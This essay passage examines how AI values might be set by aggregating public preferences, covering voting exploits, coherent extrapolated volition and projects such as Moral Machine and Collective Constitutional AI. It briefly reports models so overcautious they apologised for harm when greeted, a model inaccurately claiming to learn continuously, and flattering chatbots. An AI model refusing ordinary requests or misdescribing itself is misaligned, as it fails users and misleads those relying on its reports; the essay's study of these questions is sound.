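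In the example, Bob gets the highest possible utility from one option and the lowest possible from all the others. Suppose there are m options and an ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the other half. If we rescale everyone's utilities to a variance of 1, the gap between a good option and a bad one is 2 for the ordinary person and m/√(m − 1), or roughly √m, for Bob. This is because Bob is indifferent between nearly all the options, so the rescaling has to stretch his one preference to reach the same variance.

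| Number of options | Bob's gap | Ordinary people he can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.05 | 5 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10²² | 100 billion | 50 billion |

A powerful AI could arrange the world in far more than 10²² ways, though no ballot paper could list that many options. If the only option Bob accepts is for the AI to hand control to a successor built exactly to his design, he gets it, even if everyone else considers it the worst possible outcome.

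Researchers who measure distortion often require each person's utilities to be non-negative and sum to 1, which favours Bob even more. He gets 1 from his favourite, while someone who likes 50 of 100 options equally, and no others, gets 0.02 from each, so Bob can outvote 49 such people. Giving everyone the same gap between their best and worst options would solve this, since any two people who cared as much as Bob could outvote him. But on that scale, 51 people who wanted persecution more than anything else would outvote their 49 victims.

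### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

Another approach, which comes from a version of coherent extrapolated volition, is to give the majority a reason to compromise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the original idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposing that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense he wants box B. The AI would work out such wishes for everyone and act where they agree. Yudkowsky did not intend this as a simple majority vote. A weak, confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, and stopping something would take less agreement than doing it.

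In the parliamentary version, each person has a delegate who knows what that person would want. The delegates negotiate assuming that if they fail to agree, one ballot drawn at random will decide everything. If the minority's favourite option would leave each member of the 51% majority 1 unit worse off, the random ballot is worth 0.51 × 0.01 − 0.49 × 1, or about −0.48, to each of them, so they would much rather agree to live in peace.

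But the same fallback rewards people for wanting to hurt others. Suppose 99% of people would choose a shared future worth 1 unit to each person, and 1% would choose something else. What everyone outside the 1% can expect from the random ballot depends on what that small group wants to do to them:

| Value of the 1% group's choice to everyone else | Value of the random ballot to everyone else |
|---|---|
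| 0 (the group takes everything) | 0.99 |
| −10 | 0.89 |
| −50 | 0.49 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 |

A group that only wants everything for itself can demand about 1% of the shared future's value, since the others will refuse any deal that gives them less than 99%. If the group would create a hell 100 times as bad as the shared future is good, the others would rather give up that future than risk the ballot. This gives the most bargaining power to people who sincerely want to do the most harm.

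Yudkowsky accepted this objection in a 2023 note on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He credited Cederborg and gave the example of a 1% minority and a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good. He concluded that nobody should use the random ballot as a starting point, and that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not clever enough to build such an AI.

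The size of the advantage depends on how bad things can get. If nothing could be more than ten times as bad as the shared future is good, the hateful 1% could demand only about 11% of that future's value. That would still be 11 times as much as a merely selfish group of the same size could get.

Cederborg traces the mistake to borrowing an idea designed for a different problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Moral theories rarely require rival theories to suffer, but some of the world's billions of people think heretics deserve eternal torture. Developers could drop the random ballot, but then a solid majority would have no reason to negotiate.

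### Allowing only changes that hurt nobody

A further proposal keeps the random ballot but limits the delegates to options that leave nobody worse off than if the AI did not exist. This rules out the persecution, but Cederborg objects that in a population of billions it also rules out every other option. Suppose a believer would rather have no AI than one that leaves a heretic unpunished, while the heretic would rather have no AI than be punished. Whether or not the AI punishes the heretic, one of them is worse off than with no AI.

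Most conflicts are easier to settle than this. A spiteful man might lose one unit of utility for every unit that any of his nine neighbours gains. If each neighbour gains one unit and the AI gives the man goods worth ten, he is one unit better off and nobody is worse off. Only someone whom no amount of goods would compensate can block every option. But the proposal fails if one such person has this kind of conflict with just one other person, and where compensation is possible, the spiteful man receives ten times as much as each neighbour because of his spite.

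Cederborg concludes that the details of these proposals matter less than what they have in common. An AI that does what a group wants will form preferences about each member, and no member has any real influence over the preferences about them. Suppose everyone except Dave wants him to stop enjoying cracking his knuckles. Everyone, including Dave, feels equally strongly, and the AI could change his personality without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change him, but it would leave him alone if he had a real say over what it wants for him.

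So the two aims can conflict, but not every aggregation rule would have to change Dave. A rule that met Amartya Sen's condition of minimal liberalism could let Dave alone decide his personality and still combine everyone's preferences about other matters. Under Cederborg's definition, an AI that followed such a rule would not be doing what the group wants, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.

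### Would people still want this after reflection?

These examples assume that hostile wishes would survive better information and longer thought. Yudkowsky expected that many would not. In one of his examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real reason is that he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he understood himself better, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky thought most people wish they were better than they are, though he admitted this was only an intuition and called it "worthless reasoning".

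Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection. They might take away the other 20%'s say, or vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to build in a bill of rights to prevent it, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. At most, he would appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off.

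Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would first work out what everyone on Earth would want after reflection. It would then work out whether the project's contributors, after similar reflection, would accept the result. If they would reject it, the AI would start again, leaving out the wishes of anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject the new result too, the AI would shut down. This procedure could stop a cruel majority, but it gives a veto to whoever builds the AI.

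A reader of Cederborg's post objected that the problem is unlikely to arise, because people who build a powerful AI would rather give it their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg hopes this is right but thinks relying on it would be unsafe. Developers might start with an AI that follows instructions and use it to build one that acts for humanity as a whole. Arbital recommends a similar order, starting with a more limited AI.

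### People and animals without a vote

Unlike the 49%, children, animals and future people usually have no vote, and the outcome can depend entirely on whether anyone counts their interests. Suppose 100 people are deciding how an AI system should run livestock farms. Cheap meat benefits 95 of them by one unit each, and the other five care so much about the animals that the cruelty involved harms them by ten units each. Counting only these people, cheap meat produces a net gain of 45 units. If the farms hold 1,000 animals and each loses one unit, counting them too turns that gain into a loss of 955 units.

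Yudkowsky would have the AI consult every living human, including young children and people who have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out animals. If people ought to care about animals, then well-informed people will decide to, and the AI will protect the animals. The wishes an AI might work out for an animal could also be alarming. People who care strongly about animals can also use some of their influence to protect them. In the farm example, though, the five people who care about the animals are too few to protect them.

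Arbital also argues that animals, unlike people, are not sponsoring the project and will not get angry if it leaves them out. This may be a good reason for people to accept the arrangement, since it could prevent a fight over who controls the AI. But it is hard to see why an animal's suffering should matter less because the animal can't object. A reader commenting on the page lists other possible electorates, such as everyone who has ever lived or future generations, and finds none of them an obvious choice.

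Giving someone a vote does not always protect them either. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult. An AI that followed only the baby's wishes might turn the baby into a superhumanly capable infant instead of helping it grow up. Adults would have to decide what is good for the child. They would also have to decide what is good for future people, which is harder because their decisions affect who will be born.

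If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, giving each system one vote would let a company gain a million votes by running a million copies of a model.

### Who decides who votes?

Baum argues that using a vote to settle who should have a vote is circular. Designers must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Those decisions determine what counts as society's values, so society's values can't guide them.

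Suppose a town has 100 adults and 30 teenagers. All the teenagers and 40 of the adults think teenagers should have a vote, and the other 60 adults disagree. If only adults vote, they exclude the teenagers by 60 to 40, but if everyone votes, they include the teenagers by 70 to 60. Either electorate would vote to keep its own membership, so somebody has to choose between them before the vote. Similarly, people need a voting rule before they can vote on which rule to use.

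Electorates can still change who can vote later. All-male parliaments gave women the vote, and Yudkowsky suggests that humanity, once consulted, could decide to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. This is consistent with Baum's argument, which is about the initial choice. But chimpanzees cannot campaign for the vote as women did, and an electorate that can admit new members may also be able to expel existing ones.

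### Wrongs that nobody notices

A majority may do great harm without realising it is doing anything wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies are probably guilty of this now. Williams uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility.

One of Williams's arguments is historical. Nearly every past society did something that now looks appalling, such as slavery, wars of conquest or torture, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right, especially since our parents' generation clearly did not.

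His other argument is that a society can go wrong in many different ways. It might be mistaken about the moral status of animals or fetuses, how many people it should imprison, or how much it owes the world's poor. Suppose there are 15 independent questions, and on each one we are 95% sure we are not making a catastrophic mistake. The probability that we are making no such mistake on any of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not to be making at least one.

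As with the jury theorem, the figure depends on the errors being independent. The chance of making at least one of the 15 would be only 5% if they always occurred together, and 75% if no two could occur together. Williams notes that some possible errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. He also believes that a full list would have many more than 15 entries, some with a probability well above 5%.

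Several of Williams's examples involve victims who cannot vote. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, killing 100 million pigs a year in the United States is comparable to killing a million people. There may also be victims whom almost nobody has thought of. In a footnote, he considers the possibility that one half of each human brain contains a second conscious mind, which the other half dominates. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, calls this thought experiment "fanciful" but agrees that, if it were true, it would be a major moral tragedy.

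Williams acknowledges that the argument will not persuade people who deny that there are moral facts beyond what individuals and societies believe. He answers the possible objection that an innocent mistake is not wrongdoing by arguing that a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the world still lived a morally disastrous life. For the victims of a mistaken AI policy, it would make little difference whether the voters were to blame.

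A more awkward objection is that we judge past societies by present values, which by Williams's own account are probably wrong in some respects. But the argument depends only on a few judgments we can be confident of, such as that slavery was wrong, even if we doubt others. If he is right, an AI that made the values of today's majority permanent would probably preserve some serious wrong. Williams recommends instead that we make moral and intellectual progress a priority and stay flexible enough to change course quickly.

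In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) also write that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". One possible reason they examine for that record is that natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

Arguments of this type are called evolutionary debunking arguments. If you learned that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes this belief, you would no longer have any reason to hold it, though it might still be true. If people undervalue animals or conscious AI systems only because favouring one's own group once gave an evolutionary advantage, their confidence in excluding them is equally unjustified. Dale and Saad suggest that such arguments could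 affect whose preferences an AI takes into account. Developers might include digital minds in the group, leave out preferences that rest on discredited beliefs about outsiders, or require respect for animals whatever the group prefers.

Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are very controversial. If evolution discredits every value it has influenced, we have no reliable values left to correct the others. Even a narrower argument against favouring one's own group might count against caring especially about friends and family. Anyone who excluded some voters' preferences, or otherwise overruled the majority, would share the voters' evolutionary history and would probably have grown up with many of the same blind spots.

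## What happened when AI systems were built from public votes?

Researchers and companies have asked people how AI systems should behave and used the answers to build or revise those systems. The first very large attempt concerned driverless cars.

### Voting on driverless cars

In Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a driverless car is about to crash and the player chooses between two outcomes. For example, the car might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill a man and his dog crossing on a red light. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. According to MIT News, most players would spare law-abiding bystanders rather than jaywalkers.

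The project began as a study of people's opinions, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts, but some of the same researchers then used the answers to automate decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, took about 18 million choices by 1.3 million players, or about 14 each, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They described each outcome by features, such as the number of victims and their ages, and estimated how much weight each player gave to each feature.
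2. They averaged the weights of all players into a single model of society's preferences.
3. When a car faces a dilemma, the model predicts how voters would rank the possible outcomes, and a voting rule picks one.

The car would use this procedure only if it had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not settle what to do.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step, because plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule all accept the outcome with the highest average score. Three rules picked three different winners from the 23 ballots in an earlier section, but here the averaging has already removed the conflicts between voters by the third step. The averaging is therefore the aggregation rule that matters. The combined model gives each outcome one score and treats differences between people's rankings as random noise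 around it, so it can't represent a majority cycle or a group that consistently wants the opposite of everyone else.

A smaller project used public judgments more cautiously. Noothigattu and colleagues describe how Rachel Freedman and her co-authors asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient, then used the answers only to break ties between plans that matched the largest possible number of patients with donors. Even so, the weights drawn from those answers reflected how many people preferred one patient to another, not how much better it would be to treat that patient.

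### How many disputes does a minority win?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what averaging does to a minority. Suppose 70% of voters care only about how many people a car saves, and 30% care only about whether those people were obeying the law. We can draw each group's weights as an arrow, with the two arrows at right angles. The average gives a weight of 0.7 to numbers and 0.3 to the law, so its arrow lies 23.2° from the majority's. If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

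angle between the average and the majority / angle between the minority and the majority = 23.2 / 90, or about 26%.

So 30% of the voters win 26% of the disputes. They do worse as the two groups move further apart:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputes that a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

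When two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, combining them mainly shortens the longer one, and the result points the majority's way.

These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. If people can misreport their weights, the majority can cancel out the minority's reports. In the 90° case, the majority could pretend to prefer saving jaywalkers by reporting a weight of 0.90 on numbers and −0.43 on obeying the law. The average weight on the law is then 0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, so the car ignores whether people are jaywalking and the minority wins no disputes. Neither group can do better by changing its report, so the outcome is stable.

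Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome. With a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists unless the groups are at least about 155° apart. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate if they know the group sizes and the direction of the average.

The model has only two groups, and the members of each group agree on everything, so the exact figures would not carry over to a real population. Moral Machine's players also had little reason to misreport their views, because it began as a survey. They would have more reason if they knew their answers would influence how real cars behave.

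The obvious alternatives to averaging also have problems. Taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which follows one voter drawn at random, gives the 30% minority a 30% chance of deciding and removes any reason to lie. But Feffer and colleagues note that economists have called such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance.

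### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults in age, gender, income and region, but all had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

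Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127. After the organisers removed duplicates and any that were hateful, irrelevant or unworkable, 275 remained.

Polis divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted, with about two-thirds in the larger group. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has about 76% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass.

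*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but a statement needed far more than a bare majority to pass. Even if everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement, the smaller group could block it if more than about 28% of its members did not. The researchers chose this cut-off because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic had written itself, rather than because it was fair.

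The rule protects only the groups that Polis detects. Ten blind users with otherwise ordinary opinions would not show up as a separate group among 1,000 people. Even so, one of the public's 75 principles favours responses that are accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention. But voters could agree with it without saying what they would give up for it. The final constitution omits one of the organisers' 21 statements, a proposal to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. No principle mentions animals, though one opposes cruelty.

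Statements that divided the groups were left out, including one that an AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. This kept either group from imposing its view on the other, but the model would still have to answer questions on which the two views conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. Some of the principles that passed, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", are hard to disagree with and give little guidance.

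Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model did not give a view.

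The public model's answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's principles favoured impartiality, so following them made the model refuse to give an opinion more often.

Much of the outcome also depended on decisions that nobody voted on. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" by apologizing for being harmful. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness training data less weight. The tests did not directly measure whether the models followed their constitutions, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows each of its principles.

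### Checking a company's rules against public opinion

OpenAI started from rules it had already written. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise that followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part in the fuller exercise, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. For each of five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, each participant ranked four responses and explained the ranking.

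An AI model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

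OpenAI treated these rankings as a consultation and kept the final say, rather than using a voting rule to turn them into decisions. Researchers and an AI model proposed changes to the Model Spec where disagreement was greatest, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers were least likely to adopt proposals to change the highest-ranking rules. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

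The reviewers could consider risks that participants had no reason to think about. Someone who ranks four replies to one political question isn't asked whether the same behaviour would allow mass manipulation. But a company that can correct a mistaken majority in this way can also overrule a correct one, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which has happened.

The exercise did little for minorities, because OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It did suggest that future models could have several sets of default behaviour. OpenAI was still investing in collective alignment in March 2026.

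### Who gains and who loses?

Feffer and colleagues count how many disputes each group wins, which doesn't show how much the disputes matter to that group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) compares methods by how much each person gains or loses relative to a model that chooses at random.

We can apply their measure to the earlier case in which leaving out image descriptions gives 90 users one unit of utility each and takes 20 units from each of ten blind users:

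| Method | How often the model leaves descriptions out | Effect on each of the 90 | Effect on each of the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | +0.5 | −10 | −55 |
| Random dictatorship | 90% | +0.4 | −8 | −44 |
| Highest total welfare | 0% | −0.5 | +10 | +55 |
| Nobody worse off than with random choices | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random dictatorship gives the blind users their proportional share of the decisions but still leaves them far worse off. The last method is an example of what Wojtowicz and colleagues call harm-bounded alignment, which maximises total welfare but limits how much any person can lose. A limit of zero forces the model to choose at random when there is only one issue, but with many issues a model can give people what they want on some and compensate them on others.

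They also prove that RLHF has the same overall effect as picking a random annotator for each question and copying that person's choice. The proof assumes that the training questions resemble those the model gets in use, and that the model gives each answer about as often as annotators prefer it, as it does under the light push in the first section.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used existing data on how people would allocate kidneys, distribute donated food, choose between chatbot responses and resolve Moral Machine's dilemmas. Feffer and colleagues describe the project that produced the food data. Volunteers at a nonprofit helped build an algorithm by comparing options in pairs, and a Borda count combined their preferences. For each dataset, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated every person's preferences and calculated the effect of each method, without training new systems.

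The chatbot responses had been judged by 2,387 people. On this data, RLHF, random dictatorship and even the method that maximised total welfare each left some people worse off than random choices would have. Harm-bounded alignment kept everyone above the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the limit became stricter. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people. Among them, the method can't distinguish those with an unusual need, like the blind users, from those with an unusual wish to see others lose, like the spiteful neighbour in the previous section.

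In theory, random dictatorship can be arbitrarily bad when a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. That pattern did not occur in these four datasets, and the method lost only a limited part of the possible welfare. People mostly wanted the same things on kidneys and food, though they differed in how strongly, while they disagreed about what they wanted on chatbot responses and car accidents.

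The estimates depend on the features the researchers used to describe each option, such as the 15 used for the chatbot responses. The calculation leaves out any need that these features don't capture. The researchers also inferred the strength of people's preferences from their choices, so someone who chooses consistently can appear to care more than someone who hesitates.

### Could any of these exercises have exposed a mistaken majority?

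These projects can show what a sample of people wants, how much they agree, and where a company's rules differ from their views. In the public constitution project, the median gap between the shares of votes for and against a statement was 75 percentage points. Such results are useful evidence of how acceptable a set of rules would be to people like the participants, but the participants could all share the same mistake.

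*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* raises the question of how to tell whether a system's choice is moral. If we score a car by how often it matches most players' choices, it gets a perfect score for copying the majority, even if the majority is wrong. Defending the view that a jaywalker's life should count as much as anyone else's takes an argument from ethics or law, because the scores only measure agreement with the majority. The welfare comparisons have the same limit, because Wojtowicz and colleagues infer people's welfare from their choices. By that measure, a flattering chatbot benefits everyone who chooses it.

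Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that combining many people's moral views could produce a better system than any one person's, because individual mistakes would be "washed out". But *The Moral Machine experiment* found that countries fall into three broad clusters by their moral preferences, and that the differences between countries correlate with their institutions and cultures. People's moral mistakes are therefore unlikely to be independent, as the jury theorem requires them to be.

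The public constitution led to one recognisable error, which was factual. Participants had approved a principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve". The other model gave the more accurate answer that its initial training had fixed its knowledge. The researchers could check these answers against how they had built the models, but they could not check in this way whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights.

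## Can a mistaken majority be corrected without handing the decision to a few?

Suppose the public votes on a yes-or-no question about an AI model's behaviour, and a panel of reviewers may overrule the result. If the panel steps in whenever it disagrees, the model always does what the panel wants and the vote makes no difference. This is an improvement only if the panel is right more often than the majority, and people who disagree about the question will often disagree about whether the panel is. To leave the public some power, a remedy has to limit what anyone may overrule, or change how people vote and how their votes count.

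### Rights and vetoes

One option is to take certain decisions out of the vote. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on everything built there. A proposal to build a mosque would probably lose, because most voters consider Islam a false religion. Masley calls this homogenising democracy, which makes everyone live by the majority's values. Pluralist democracy instead gives people with different beliefs some control over how they are governed, and points at which they can block a decision.

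A right to build places of worship would protect the mosque without anyone having to decide which religion is true. A judge can enforce that right without understanding religion better than the majority does, because the judge only has to recognize that this decision isn't the majority's to make. Rights of this kind work against majorities that harm others, but they don't correct a majority's factual mistakes, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds.

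Somebody still has to write the list of rights, and Yudkowsky expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. Voters could not correct those mistakes if no vote can remove a right. Vetoes also favour whatever happens when people fail to agree. If any of ten groups can block a change, and each independently objects to one change in ten, only 35% of changes go through. With 50 groups, about 0.5% do. On the livestock farms, the existing practice is the harmful one, so a veto for farmers would protect it.

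Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that restrictions on what a very capable AI may do would not protect people it wanted to hurt, because it would find ways around them. He would instead act when the AI acquires its goals, by giving each person meaningful influence over its preferences about that person. He considers this influence insufficient for safety, but necessary because a group and its members are different kinds of thing, so what the group wants may be terrible for a member. Similarly, someone who wants their mind uploaded to a computer may not mind if every cell in their body dies.

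This proposal seems to avoid the deadlock between the believer and the heretic described earlier. The believer's wish to see the heretic punished concerns the heretic, so the heretic would have influence over whether the AI adopts it. But many preferences concern several people. If two patients need the same donated kidney, giving each influence over what the AI wants for them does not settle who should get it. Somebody would also have to act for infants and animals, who can't use such influence themselves.

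### Protecting the worst off

Another approach keeps everyone's preferences in the calculation but gives more weight to people who would otherwise do badly. Take the earlier choice between a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 and one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, and add a third response:

| Response | First half | Second half | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
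| X | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 6 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 9 | 1.5 |

X and Y have the same average utility, but Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, is higher for X. Because the two groups are the same size, multiplying one utility from each group gives the same ranking as multiplying everyone's. The maximin rule, which ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person, also puts X above Y. Nash welfare ranks Z first because the first half gains so much, while maximin still ranks X first.

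Nash welfare avoids one difficulty with comparing people's utilities, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking does depend on where zero is set. Nash welfare ranks 2 for everyone above 3.5 for half and 1 for the other half, since 2 × 2 is more than 3.5 × 1. If we add 10 to every utility, the products become 144 and 148.5, and the ranking reverses. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as zero utility.

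*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the maximin rule to groups of annotators. The method sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and fits a separate reward model to each group. The developer then trains one language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' average scores, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

They also prove what they call an impossibility result for ordinary RLHF. It shows that the gap between how well a group does under ordinary RLHF and how well it would do with a model trained only for it is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. If two groups are equally distinctive, the minimum gap for one with 10% of the population is nine times that for one with 90%. No single model can be ideal for groups that want opposite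 things, so the maximin method can redistribute the loss but not remove it.

In one test, a majority wanted film reviews to be positive and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted them short and didn't care about tone. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews but didn't keep them short. Reviews that were both positive and short would have satisfied both groups, so the minority's loss was avoidable.

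When groups do conflict, maximin rewards whoever is hardest to please. Suppose each of two groups rates its own favourite response 10 and the other group's 5. Maximin then chooses each response half the time. If the second group instead rates the other response 0, whether sincerely or by exaggerating, maximin chooses that group's favourite two-thirds of the time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that methods that weigh how strongly people feel may be more open to such exaggeration.

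Two newer methods also protect people who would otherwise do badly. The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues limits each person's loss, and that of Brodkey and colleagues gives a guarantee for each listed group. All these methods can help people with unusually large stakes, such as the blind users, if their need shows up in the data. But none of them corrects a false belief or protects anyone whose interests the developer never measures.

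### Deliberation and better information

If the trouble is that voters are mistaken, the most direct remedy is to help them find out. This leaves the decision with the majority. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A round has three stages:

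1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule uses these predictions to choose a few drafts. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the rule picks a winner.
3. The participants criticise the winning statement, the system writes revised versions, and they rank these too.

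Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. Discussion through the machine brought people closer to agreement. The larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer to agreement.

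Minorities kept some influence. They made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. The results were similar in an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, where support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

These experiments measured agreement, and people can agree on something false. Discussion strengthened the initial majority more often than the minority: the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26%. The assembly left out the expert testimony that such events usually include. The system does not check facts either, and its developers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

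Trials with a correct answer are a better test of whether discussion corrects mistakes. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person saw only part of the evidence, so members had to share what they knew. In some groups, an AI model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, but it was not given the correct answer. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without the model. Groups with the model were also more likely to be unanimous, so part of the gain may come from greater agreement among people who already knew the answer.

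*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is closer to the case of a mistaken majority. In 281 groups of five, people chose a city to host a sporting event, and every member's own information favoured the same wrong city. An older AI model got groups to mention about three more of the 30 available facts, but only 23% of those groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help. That difference could be due to chance. The groups with the AI model had the information but did not use it well, since 63% of them would have chosen correctly if they had counted the good and bad facts they mentioned.

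In the hiring task, members had evidence favoring different candidates, so they had a reason to keep comparing evidence. The two experiments also differed in the AI model, the timing of its messages and the size of the groups, so they do not prove that a shared mistake explains the different results. But they give little reason to expect discussion to correct an error that nearly everyone starts with.

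Discussion can even mislead a majority that started out right. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a case where five pieces of evidence favour option A and four favour B, so A is better. Three people each have three pieces, and two of them initially support A. The third, trying to correct what looks like a mistake, reveals two pieces of evidence for B. The others change their minds, everyone agrees on B, and the discussion stops before the rest of the evidence for A comes out. In larger groups, some people may still support A and present that evidence, which can reverse the error. This is a reason not to treat agreement as the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from the researcher Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

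Hearing opposing arguments may correct a mistaken majority better than seeking common ground does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AI models that argued for different answers. Average accuracy therefore moved from below 50% to above it, which matters a great deal for a majority vote. Questioning a single AI expert did not help, but the researchers had assigned that expert the false answer as often as the true one. Debate did not reliably improve the accuracy of AI judges, so a developer could not count on the same gain from simulated voters.

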